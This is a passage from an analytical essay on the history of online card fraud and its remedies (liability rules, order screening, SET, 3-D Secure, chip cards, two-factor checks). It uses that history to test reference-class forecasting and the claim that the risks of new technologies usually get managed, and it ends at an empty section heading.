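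*Electronic Commerce* (Bohm, Brown and Gladman, 2000) describes a police constable who asked for such a refund. The bank insisted that only he could have made the withdrawals, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud, which lost him his post. After the bank refused to give the defence evidence about how its computers worked, he won his appeal and got his post back.

Anderson (2015) recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* that about 2,000 people sued 13 British banks for a total of £2 million. In June 1992 the responsible minister had said that errors affected at most two withdrawals out of the three million made each day. Under pressure from the litigation, the official error rate rose to one in 34,000 withdrawals. Anderson, who advised the customers suing the banks, guessed that it was one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a cash machine weekly for 50 years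 would experience an error.

Anderson thought that denying every complaint also made the banks less secure. Dishonest employees knew that nobody would believe the customer, and a bank without central records of complaints could not see patterns in them. American banks had to refund customers, which he said had encouraged them to invest in encryption and cameras. False claims under the refund rule cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

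But liability did not make American banks especially careful. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, and by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed the tamper-resistant hardware meant to protect customers' PINs. *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* puts card fraud at 1% of spending in the United States, 0.2% in Britain and under 0.1% in France and Spain. The American figure looks too high beside Visa's overall rate of 0.07% in 2001, but the explanation for the ranking is plausible. American banks sent out huge numbers of pre-approved cards to win customers and wrote off the resulting fraud as a cost of doing business. A bank that bears the losses has a reason to keep its total costs low, and tolerating fraud is sometimes cheaper than preventing it.

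American cardholders have been liable for little of the loss from card fraud. The card networks' "zero liability" policies waive even the $50 that the law allows, and carelessness does not raise a customer's legal liability for debit card fraud. Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* how the networks' rules divided the loss between banks and merchants when customers still signed receipts. In a shop, the issuing bank generally paid if the merchant had swiped the card and obtained a signature. For a remote order, the merchant paid unless it had checked the billing address, shipped the goods there and kept proof of delivery.

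### When the party that pays can do little

Bohm and colleagues argued that British banks were putting the risk of online fraud on the wrong people. Under an 1882 law, a bank that pays a forged cheque bears the loss, however good the forgery, so it can decide how closely to inspect each signature. A customer can notice that a card is missing and call the bank, but if her online password leaks, she still has it and has no sign that a thief does too.

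Even so, the Halifax, the Bank of Scotland and Prudential's online bank, Egg, made customers liable without limit for fraudulent instructions until they reported a problem. Some banks asked customers for, say, the third, sixth and seventh characters of a password, which are hard to work out without writing the password down, but forbade them to write it down. Bohm and colleagues thought such terms were unfair and failed to encourage banks to develop adequate security. The terms were not commercially necessary, since the Co-operative Bank and Lloyds TSB limited the customer's liability to £50, and one card issuer reduced it to zero for fraud over the Internet.

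Online merchants similarly bore most of the losses but saw only a card number, while the issuing bank, which knew the cardholder, could pass the loss on to the merchant. *Fraud Management in the Credit Card Industry* (Burns and Stanley, 2002), a summary of a workshop with an Internet-based card issuer, concluded that this was why no strong coalition had formed to solve the problem. Merchants had the most to gain from a common system for verifying buyers, but were unlikely to invest until banks, card networks and customers had agreed on one.

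Naftali Bennett, who ran the payment security company Cyota, told American Banker that thieves who steal card numbers from one website usually use them at another. The second business therefore often bore the loss caused by the first one's poor security.

Douglass suspected that cardholders would take more care if they were liable for more of the losses from fraud. He cites a Canadian survey in which 37% of people did not shield their PIN even when they thought someone could see it, and 60% did not when they believed nobody was watching. But he also thought that higher liability would undermine confidence in cards and would not be politically viable. It would not have helped the people whose card numbers were stolen from Target, because they could not have prevented the theft.

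So the claim that whoever bears the loss will prevent it holds only if that party can do something about it. European figures might one day allow a better test. The EBA and ECB report that customers' share of card fraud losses ranges from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. But these countries also differ in how they interpret the law, how they report losses and how people pay, so simply comparing their fraud rates would prove little.

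### How a shop screens an order

Merchants could not verify buyers, but they could refuse suspicious orders. By the early 2000s, a careful online shop did this in roughly five steps:

1. Approval. The issuing bank confirms that the account is good and that nobody has reported the card stolen.
2. Address check. The bank compares the billing address the buyer typed with the one in its records. This stops a thief who has only the card number, but is little use for downloads or for gifts sent elsewhere.
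3. Security code. The buyer types the three digits printed on the back of the card. A thief who copied the number from a receipt does not have them.
4. Score. Software adds up warning signs, such as an Internet connection far from the billing address or a run of orders with consecutive card numbers. Criminals could download programs that generated such numbers.
5. Manual review. An employee looks at the doubtful orders and may call the buyer.

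Thieves learned to get past these checks. A criminal could call the issuing bank, pose as the cardholder and change the address on the account so that the address check would approve his order. ClearCommerce, which sold screening software, told American Banker in about 2003 that the fraud rate on orders that passed the address check had risen from at most 0.25% to 0.95% in roughly six months. That was higher than the rate on orders that had failed the check, which surprised the company.

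A shop also has to decide how strict to be. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders of $100, of which 100 are fraudulent. It earns $20 on a genuine order. On a fraudulent one it loses $80 worth of goods and a $15 chargeback fee, or $95 in total. Its software ranks the orders by how suspicious they look, and the shop refuses those at the top of the list:

| Orders refused | Frauds stopped | Good orders refused | Fraud losses | Lost profit | Total cost |
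|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | $4,750 | $1,000 | $5,750 |
| 400 | 75 | 325 | $2,375 | $6,500 | $8,875 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 910 | $950 | $18,200 | $19,150 |

Refusing 1,000 orders stops 90% of the fraud but costs the shop twice as much as not screening at all. Refusing an order saves money only if the chance of fraud is above about 17%, which is the $20 profit on a good order divided by the sum of that profit and the $95 loss on a fraudulent one. The 300 orders ranked just below the 100 most suspicious include only 25 frauds, or 8%, so refusing all 300 loses money. Manual review may do better. If an employee reviews those 300 orders at $4 each, catches 20 of the 25 frauds and wrongly turns away 15 good customers, the total cost falls from $5,750 to $5,350.

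By contrast, suppose a company sells $100 software downloads that cost it $5 each to supply. It earns $95 on a genuine order and loses only $20 on a fraudulent one, including the fee, so it should refuse an order only if the chance of fraud is above 83%. This may help explain why Celent found such high fraud rates at some software sellers. The main restraint on accepting risky orders is that a bank may stop handling card payments for a shop with too many disputes.

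It is hard to say how much screening reduced fraud. As screening spread between 2000 and 2012, the share of revenue that North American merchants lost to fraud fell by three-quarters, but other things changed as well. *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* mentions an electrical goods chain in the New York area that cut fraud by 82% in a year by training staff to notice customers who bought expensive goods without much interest in their features. The chain also rewarded staff for each bad card they caught, which a website cannot copy. The book describes general fraud-detection software more skeptically, saying that its sellers took credit when fraud fell and kept quiet when it rose.

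### Why SET failed and SSL spread

SET was an attempt to verify the buyer and hide the card number from the merchant at the same time. The buyer first installed "wallet" software and obtained a certificate for her own public key. A purchase then worked like this:

1. Her software wrote two messages. The order listed the goods and the price, and only the merchant could decrypt it. The payment instruction contained the price and the card number, and only the merchant's bank could decrypt it.
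2. The software calculated a short fingerprint of each message and signed the two fingerprints together. This tied the payment to that particular order.
3. The merchant forwarded the payment instruction, which it could not read, with a summary of the order.
4. The bank checked the signature and the amount, consulted the card issuer if necessary, and sent the merchant a signed approval.

Banks were to treat such a payment as if the buyer had shown her card in a shop. They would bear the fraud losses, and merchants would pay lower fees. In principle, this assigned the losses to the companies best able to verify the buyer.

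*Protecting E-Commerce Systems* gives three reasons why SET failed. Many large merchants refused to give up the card numbers in their marketing databases, so the designers added a way for them to get the numbers back from their banks. Issuing certificates to every cardholder would have been enormously expensive. Customers would also have been worse off, because in many countries they would have lost the right to reverse a payment for unsatisfactory goods.

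Bohm and colleagues added that banks would probably hold a customer to any payment she appeared to have authorized. But she authorized payments with a file on her computer, which she could lose control of without noticing.

A specialist quoted in Computerworld's *Gartner Survey Sparks Debate on Net Retail Fraud* called SET "dead in the water" because merchants, who bore the losses from online fraud, did not want to invest in the infrastructure. This suggests that liability alone does not make merchants invest in security. A merchant who paid for SET would have gained nothing until banks and shoppers adopted it too.

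SSL required much less of everyone. It came with the browser, the shop needed only a certificate, and the shopper needed to do nothing. A shop could install it without waiting for anyone else and immediately reassure nervous customers. SSL did not prevent orders placed with stolen numbers, but it also left everyone's rights and liabilities unchanged.

In early 1997 Forrester analyst David Weisman told American Banker that people would happily use their cards online once Visa and MasterCard said they could. He expected SET to bring this about, but people shopped online without it.

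SET's goal may have been achievable even though SET failed. Banks could have issued card numbers that worked only with SET, so thieves who stole them from a merchant could not have used them. A few issuers offered single-use numbers, but Burns and Stanley report that these did not catch on. Customers had to log in to the issuer's website for each purchase, and the fraud this prevented would not have cost them anything.

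### Security rules and shoppers' passwords

From 2001 Visa required its merchants to follow ten security rules. Among other things, they had to install a firewall, keep their software up to date, and encrypt the card data they stored or sent. The card networks later combined their separate rules into a common standard, PCI DSS.

Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner doubted that the networks could enforce such rules. She told American Banker that merchants had little incentive to encrypt data or hire auditors, and that checking thousands of sites would take "armies of people". Another analyst said that many website administrators were reluctant to install security updates because they feared disrupting their sites.

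TJX was still sending card data unencrypted for approval when thieves captured it, years after Visa's rules had called for encryption. The rules may still have prevented other thefts, which would have left no record. TJX also paid card-issuing banks, so the company that lost the data bore some of the resulting costs.

Visa launched a simpler way to verify buyers, Verified by Visa, in December 2001, and MasterCard followed with SecureCode. Both used a method known as 3-D Secure. At checkout, a window connected to the issuing bank displayed a phrase or picture that the cardholder had chosen earlier, so that she could tell the window was genuine. She then typed a password. If the bank accepted it, the bank became liable for fraud on that payment instead of the merchant.

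Litan expected that once issuers had to bear these losses, they would make their customers sign up. But in 2009 Douglass found that use of the system in the United States was surprisingly low. Merchants who had tried to make customers enrol had annoyed them. Issuers had little reason to push the system, because each verified payment shifted a possible loss from the merchant to them. They could prevent such losses, but they could also avoid them by leaving the system unused, in which case the merchant went on paying.

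### Chip cards and the move online

In the early 1990s, gangs were forging cards with numbers copied from discarded receipts. Visa added a three-digit code to the magnetic stripe. The code did not appear on receipts, and forgers could not calculate it. In the first quarter of 1994, Visa's fraud losses fell by 15.5%, while those of MasterCard, which had not yet adopted such a code, rose by 67%. The two networks had much the same shops and criminals, so the code probably explains much of the difference, though some forgers also seem to have switched to MasterCard. Criminals later got around the code by copying the entire stripe.

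A chip makes a card much harder to copy because it calculates a new code for each payment. French banks introduced chip cards in the late 1980s, and their losses fell from 0.269% of card spending in 1987 to 0.028% in 1995. Spain achieved a proportionally larger reduction without chips by making shops get the bank's approval for every payment, however small. Its losses fell from 0.21% in 1988 to 0.008% in 1991. Chips may still have been the better long-term investment.

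In Britain, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance credits chips for the decline, which began in 2008 and continued as other countries adopted them. Criminals still use counterfeits of British cards where shops rely on the magnetic stripe.

A chip doesn't protect a payment in which the buyer only types the card number, so many people expected chips to push fraud online. According to the Kansas City Fed, criminals did shift to remote payments in several countries that introduced chips in the 2000s. The United States began adopting chip cards, which use a technical standard called EMV, in 2015, and accounts of what followed seem to contradict each other. Digital Transactions' *In the Post-EMV World, Online Fraud May Decline* says that fraud executives correctly predicted a boom in online fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud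 Rates in the United States*, finds no immediate surge in the fraud rate, only a gradual rise for debit cards over the following decade.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing total losses with the fraud rate. Javelin, a research firm cited in American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?*, thought online fraud grew because shopping moved online, whether or not cards had chips. The card networks also denied that chips had caused the increase, though they had promoted chips and so had an interest in denying it.

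American criminals also had less reason to move online, because counterfeiting cards still worked. The Kansas City Fed (2026) reports that the counterfeit fraud rate for debit cards did not fall between 2015 and 2021 on networks that approve and settle a payment in separate messages, which handled most signature payments. In 2023 the rate on these networks was still 0.08%, compared with 0.022% on networks that do both in one message, usually with a PIN.

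Hayashi (2019) found that even after the move to chips, the United States had a much higher rate of in-person fraud than Australia, France or Britain, but a lower remote rate than Australia and France. This pattern fits the explanation above. Displacement is therefore probably real, but its strength depends on how thoroughly a country shuts down in-person fraud. The four countries also differ in their safeguards and in what people buy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

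### Two proofs of identity

European law removed much of the choice that had held back 3-D Secure. Since 2019 it has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, usually a combination such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. For a remote payment, the code must be valid only for that amount and payee. Banks and payment companies can skip the check for some payments, such as small ones or those they judge to be low-risk, but whichever company skips it is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

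The EBA and ECB compared card payments in 2024 with and without the two proofs. Within the European Economic Area, the fraud rate was twice as high without them. When the other party was outside the area, where the law may not apply, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. The regulators conclude that the requirement has reduced fraud, though the EBA helped write it and so has an interest in its success.

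Companies and the law, rather than chance, decide which payments get the check, so the two groups differ from the start. Payments without the check include contactless purchases in shops, where there is almost no fraud, as well as subscriptions and telephone orders. Payments with the check include chip-and-PIN purchases in shops. The true effect on an online purchase could therefore be larger or smaller than the twofold difference. Bank transfers show how misleading such a comparison can be, since those with the check had the higher fraud rate.

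One piece of evidence does suggest that the check reduces fraud. Remote card payments that companies had exempted from it as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, about the same as remote card payments in general. If the check made no difference, the exempted payments should have had clearly less fraud than average, since they were chosen for being safe. The check may be lowering fraud on the other payments, but it is also possible that companies are bad at recognising safe payments or that thieves have learned what a safe payment looks like.

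The 17-fold gap between domestic payments and those outside the area is weaker evidence. Even payments with two proofs of identity had substantially more fraud when the other party was outside the area, so something else must explain part of the gap. The regulators mention poor cooperation between companies in different countries. A better test would compare payments just below and just above €500, the limit for the low-risk exemption, although thieves who know the limit would probably keep their orders under it.

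Fraud can fall without a new law, as it did in France and Australia. In France, the remote fraud rate at domestic merchants fell from 0.314% in 2015 to 0.201% in 2019, and nearly all of the drop came before the European requirement took effect. Australia's rate fell from 0.189% in 2017 to 0.133% in 2019. *Remote Card Payment Fraud* (Hayashi 2020) notes that a central bank, trade association or industry body led a joint effort in each country. Both countries used several measures, including stronger authentication, better risk scoring and substitutes for stored card numbers, so the national figures cannot show which mattered most.

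In Britain, criminals now get around the check by tricking cardholders into revealing their one-time codes. This takes more work than using a stolen number alone, because a thief has to deceive a cardholder for each code, however many card numbers he has. But the number of remote purchase frauds reached a record in 2025, so the extra work has not made the crime unprofitable.

Losses would probably be higher without the banks' other controls. UK Finance's figures imply that banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. The value of attempted fraud grew by about 20% over that period, while losses fell by 4%. These figures depend on how banks count prevented fraud, and some of the payments they blocked may have been genuine.

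### Whether the warnings led to the remedies

If the early warnings helped to produce these defences, they are partly why losses stayed low. *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* says that fear of interception led to SSL and SET. The dates fit that account, since Szabo complained about sniffing in May 1994 and Netscape published SSL that autumn. But Netscape wanted to sell software to shops, and nervous shoppers were bad for business whether or not the danger was real, so public anxiety may have mattered more than any expert's argument.

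The best example of a warning that worked, though a small one, is Netscape's quick repair of the random-number flaw that Goldberg and Wagner had found. No thief is known to have exploited the flaw, so losses are very unlikely to have prompted the repair.

Warnings about stored card numbers took much longer to have an effect. Hallam-Baker gave one in 1995, and the card networks understood the problem well enough to design SET around it. But Visa issued its ten security rules only after the theft at CD Universe. Visa may have needed a public embarrassment before it would impose costs on merchants, or it may already have been preparing the rules. Borenstein's warning about infected home computers led to no general remedy in the 1990s.

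Many of the defences had nothing to do with warnings about the Internet. Banks had developed address checks and merchant liability for mail and telephone orders, and France adopted chips because of fraud in shops. Online merchants who received chargebacks every month already had a reason to screen orders.

Internal papers would be better evidence than dates. The minutes and budgets of Netscape, Visa or a large bank might show whether managers approved a security project because of a published warning, recent losses or a survey of worried customers. Researchers could also compare how quickly companies fixed publicly known flaws and similar ones they had learned of privately, in cases where no theft had yet occurred. They would have to account for who was able to make the repair, since Netscape could not have lifted the export limit on its keys even if warned.

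## Does this record show that the risks of new technologies usually get managed?

Online payment makes an attractive precedent. Experts warned that card numbers were not safe on the Internet, people typed them in anyway, and fraud is now a small share of remote card spending. Anyone who thinks that warnings about a newer technology are overdone can point to this record. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

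1. Past technologies raised similar alarms.
2. People managed most of those risks.
3. The new technology resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.
4. So people will probably manage its risks too.

A reasonable standard for calling a risk "managed" is that the harm stayed small enough for people to keep benefiting from the technology, and that society suffered no disaster it could not recover from. Card fraud meets this standard. Fraud that deceives bank customers is harder to judge, because society copes but some victims lose their savings.

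The argument also leaves open whether people reduced the risks because they took the warnings seriously. If they did, the record does not suggest that people can manage the risks of the next technology without similar effort.

### Forecasting from similar cases

This is an informal version of reference-class forecasting, which grew out of research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says he came across the idea in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year he asked each member to write down how much longer the book would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

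Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. He rated their team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and nobody used it. Fox had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when making his estimate.

Kahneman calls reasoning from the details of a case the inside view, and reasoning from the results of similar cases the outside view. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. In his account, a forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for what is special about the case. He considers the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

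Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turns this into three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out from reliable data how their results were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution.

Rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7% more than planners forecast. Someone who expects a new line to cost $1 billion should therefore start from about $1.45 billion. The British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004.

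Flyvbjerg warns that the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, can miss unprecedented extreme results, and that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both warnings apply to using online payment as evidence about other new technologies. Even for ordinary construction projects, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the reference class as "both art and science".

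The method was also meant to correct the tendency of people planning their own projects to be too optimistic, sometimes because they want the funding. Those who cite e-commerce want to correct excessive alarm instead, but it is much less clear that forecasters of technological risk are generally too alarmed. Of the two firms that put numbers on online fraud, Forrester was too optimistic and Celent, at least by the merchants' measure, was slightly too pessimistic.

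### The case that insecure systems have served well

The most developed argument of this kind in computer security comes from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who previously worked at Bell Labs. Its target is the forecast of a "digital Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computers that would cripple a country. James Lewis, a former technology official in the Clinton administration, first saw the phrase in 1995, according to OODA Loop. Years later Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, was still warning senators that the next Pearl Harbor could be an attack on the power grid and the financial system, as Trautman (2016) recalls in *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*

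Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, asked why none of the giant disasters had happened, although people had been giving much the same warnings for thirty years. He also asked why the world was doing so well with such insecure computers. His answer was that computers are tied to the physical world, where older protections still work:

- **Accomplices and traces.** Attackers leave records behind and make mistakes. To profit on a large scale they need helpers, for instance to launder money, and more helpers make more mistakes.
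- **Delay.** Society has contained fast technologies by slowing them down. Electronic voting machines that also produce a paper record let officials check the count afterwards.
- **Context.** Anyone can forge a signature on a fax, yet businesses relied on faxed signatures for decades. A single forged fax could seldom do much harm, because the deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers.

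The history of online payment fits this explanation well. A card number is weak proof of identity, like a faxed signature, but it works because there is also a delivery address, a monthly bill and a right to dispute charges. Thieves who had plenty of bank passwords ran short of money mules to move the stolen funds. The explanation also suggests that trouble should appear where payments no longer have a delay, as with near-instant bank transfers.

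In 2019 Odlyzko restated his case in an essay titled "Cybersecurity is not very important". According to excerpts in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), he thought accountants were right to keep security budgets low. Companies had long had simple tools for improving security but often did not use them, and nothing terrible followed. He doubted that any computer disaster had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. Most prominent computer failures had come from ordinary bugs and human mistakes, and he expected gradual patching to remain good enough.

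Odlyzko writes that one or more digital Pearl Harbors "almost surely will" happen. But he wants societies to compare that danger with those of wars, earthquakes and storms before deciding what to spend on each. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that ordinary companies should concentrate on everyday crime and keep good backups, while governments deal with the few attackers capable of a massive attack. He also conceded that companies that had lost large databases of personal information had underestimated that risk and now knew it.

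These concessions make the thesis more reasonable than its title, but also harder to test. Only attacks worse or more frequent than other kinds of disaster would refute it, so one large attack would not be enough. By the time such attacks had happened, following the advice to go on patching would have led to serious harm.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier accepted Odlyzko's account of the past. In his reply, *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (Schneier, 2019), he repeated a worry from his earlier post *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* that security becomes a matter of life and death once computers act on their own in the physical world. This is a reason to doubt that new risks resemble past ones, and if they don't, an accurate record can still be a poor guide to the risks of pacemakers, cars and power stations.

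One of Schneier's readers, who signed as JohnnyS, argued that the rarest events in computer security do most of the damage, so a past without them proves little. Another, GregW, pointed out that companies selling insecure devices have too little reason to fix them because they don't bear the harm the devices cause. Jarrod Frates, who said he had 15 years' experience in the field, defended part of Odlyzko's case, arguing that even countries in open conflict had rarely crippled each other's systems, which suggests that such attacks are rare. The *Editor's Letter* (2019) in the security newsletter Cipher raised the possibility that gradual progress might be the best anyone can achieve.

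### How many past warnings came true

A list of alarms about past technologies leaves out harms that nobody warned about, and in the 1990s almost nobody warned about criminals posing as a customer's bank. Even if people managed every risk on such a list, they might have failed to manage others.

Checking whether people managed most of the risks requires a count, and several researchers have collected past warnings. The best-known collections are two volumes from the European Environment Agency. The first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), contains 14 case studies of hazards such as X-rays, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later, the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes.

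In all 14 cases, authorities had ignored good warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), they chose topics with the help of advisers, including members of an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. Most of its cases were also ignored warnings, although PreventionWeb counts five in which a quick response was beneficial. The volumes show that a society can leave a serious danger unmanaged for generations, but because the editors looked for such cases, the volumes can't establish how often this happens.

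In a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 warnings that critics of regulation had called false alarms. Many came from a few collections, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

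| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government took measures | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, but their figure of four in 88, or 4.5%, depends heavily on the two conditions. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to 41%. Among only the 32 cases in which the risk was clearly real or the alarm clearly false,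 the share is 12.5%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a more neutral list, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had compiled. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. This suggests that newspapers' excitement over Internet security in 1995 was poor evidence of whether the fears were justified.

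A false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu and stopped after reaching 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

These collections all record whether a warning was true, but the argument depends on whether people managed the risk. The damage to the ozone layer was real, and governments eventually restricted the chemicals responsible, though too late to prevent thousands of skin cancers. Whether that is a success or a failure depends on the standard. A proper base rate would require a list of warnings drawn up before the results were known, with a record of the harm that followed and the money spent to prevent it. Without such a list, "most" in the second premise is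 a guess. Nearly all the collected cases also concern health and the environment, so they may be a poor guide to crime.

### Cloned phones and the year 2000

Cellular phone fraud is a closer comparison. *Electronic Identification as Economic Commodities in the Black Market* (Boulanger, 2005), which draws on interviews with investigators and former criminals, describes an American network, introduced in 1983, that recognised each handset by its serial number and phone number. Handsets sent both numbers over the air unencrypted. Anyone with a radio scanner and a simple decoder could collect them and program them into another phone, whose calls then went on the real subscriber's bill.

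Phone cloners intercepted numbers in transit, a kind of theft that online shoppers feared but hardly anyone has documented on the Internet. It was common with phones because the equipment was cheap and thieves could automate the capture of numbers, whereas an Internet eavesdropper first had to control part of the network. Cloning was rare until 1989 and rose sharply in 1993 and 1994. The industry's trade association estimated that phone fraud could exceed $1 billion in 1996.

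Phone companies first learned to spot unusual calls and began to require a PIN from customers who travelled outside their home area. Then they moved to digital networks that were much harder to eavesdrop on. The PIN requirement lowered the black-market price of stolen phone identities. Criminals paid $50 to $100 for one in the early 1990s, but only $1 to $5 for one without a PIN after the requirement began. By 2005 Boulanger knew of only isolated cases of cloning.

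The phone companies bore the losses, owned the network and could replace its weak part, which online merchants could not do with card payments. Even so, the repair took more than a decade. Some criminals then switched to opening phone accounts with stolen credit card details, so part of the fraud moved to another industry.

The Y2K problem was a software fault that involved no attacker. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent huge sums finding and correcting them, and little of importance failed on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often depended less on old software, and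 they benefited from repairs that suppliers made for other customers.

Y2K may have turned out well because the repairs worked or because the danger was never large. The first explanation supports making repairs after the next warning, while the second supports spending less. It is similarly unclear whether encryption prevented the theft of card numbers in transit or whether that danger was never large. Y2K is also a weak precedent for crime because everyone knew the deadline and the fault, unlike thieves, did not change in response to the repairs.

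### What made card fraud manageable

Whether a new technology resembles online payment "in the ways that matter" depends on what helped people control card fraud. Five features probably explain much of that control, and other risks share them to very different degrees.

| | Online card fraud | Cloned phones | Customers deceived into paying | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are single losses small and frequent? | Yes, about £132 per British case | Fairly, about $1,600 per phone in 1999 | Mixed, from small purchases to life savings | No, victims die |
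| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Usually | Yes, by cancelling the bill | Often not | No |
| Can those at risk insure or share the loss? | Yes | Yes, across all subscribers | Partly, through refunds | Only the money |
| How soon does it show? | Within weeks | Within weeks | After months or years in investment scams | After decades |
| Can whoever bears the loss prevent it? | Banks can, merchants only partly | Yes | Customers rarely, banks partly | Workers could not |

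People can learn by trial and error when losses are small, frequent and quick to show up. A bank that changes its fraud checks can see within a few months whether losses have fallen, and can undo the change if it was a mistake. A factory owner who introduced a safety measure against asbestos would have waited decades to see whether it worked. The European Environment Agency describes such hazards as pipelines of unstoppable consequences, because by the time the first victims fall ill, many more people have already breathed in the dust.

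Banks' ability to cancel false charges protects the system as well as the customer, because a security mistake then costs money but rarely ruins anyone.

Insurance depends on losses striking different people at different times. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 theft. An insurer can expect about ten thefts a year, rarely many more or fewer, and about $1 million in claims. Now suppose all the shops use the same software, and there is a 1% chance per year that thieves find a flaw in it and rob every shop at once. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but in a year when that happens the insurer owes $100 million. Card fraud mostly resembles the first situation, but a flaw in software that everyone uses could produce the second.

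Online card fraud did not fully have all five features, since merchants bore losses they could do little to prevent. A technology can therefore lack one of these features and still be manageable. But if it lacks most of them, the history of card fraud gives little reason to expect that its risks will be managed.

### How the choice of class changes the forecast

Suppose a company launches an app that sends money to anyone in the world within seconds, and a regulator wants to predict how serious fraud will be. The app seems to fit at least three classes of cases from this history.

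| Reference class | What happened | Forecast for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | The British fraud rate fell by 32% between 2016 and 2025, and total losses hardly changed | Fraud will settle at a small share of payments |
| Fraud by deception | British losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million | Fraud will grow and hit some customers very hard |
| Software security | Serious flaws never went away, but society coped | Break-ins will continue, mostly bearable, with a few very large thefts |

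All three summaries are accurate, so a person with a view to defend can pick whichever supports it. The choice is less arbitrary if the regulator asks what causes the losses. The customer makes the transfer herself, and a payment that reaches another country within seconds is hard to recall. In both respects the app is more like bank transfers than cards, so deception is the better class for its most likely fraud. Software security is the better class for the risk that someone robs the company itself.

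But this means studying how the app works, which is the inside view that reference classes were supposed to replace. The outside view is still a useful check on wishful thinking, but it is not enough on its own when people disagree about whether a new technology resembles earlier ones.

### How little one case adds

A formula can show how much confidence a good record justifies. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that, before seeing any cases, someone regards every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* cases, the chance of success in the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

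| Risks that people managed | Chance of managing the next one |
|---|---|
| No cases yet | 1/2, or 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
| 3 of 3 | 4/5, or 80% |
| 3 of 4 | 4/6, or 67% |
| 10 of 10 | 11/12, or 92% |
| 98 of 98 | 99/100, or 99% |

If online card payment is the only case counted, the chance that people will manage the next risk rises from 50% to 67%. Adding phone cloning and Y2K raises it to 80%, but then counting the deception of bank customers as a failure lowers it to 67% again.

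Nobody starts out knowing nothing. A historian who had studied 98 technologies, and found that people managed the risks of 80, would put the chance of success with the next one at 81/100, or 81%. One more success would raise it to 82/101, or 81.2%. A single case therefore adds little to what a well-informed person knows, and someone with no other information should still be far from certain after seeing it.

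The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same class as the new one. If someone picks e-commerce as an example because it turned out well, the sample is biased and the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest.

### When one loss outweighs all the others

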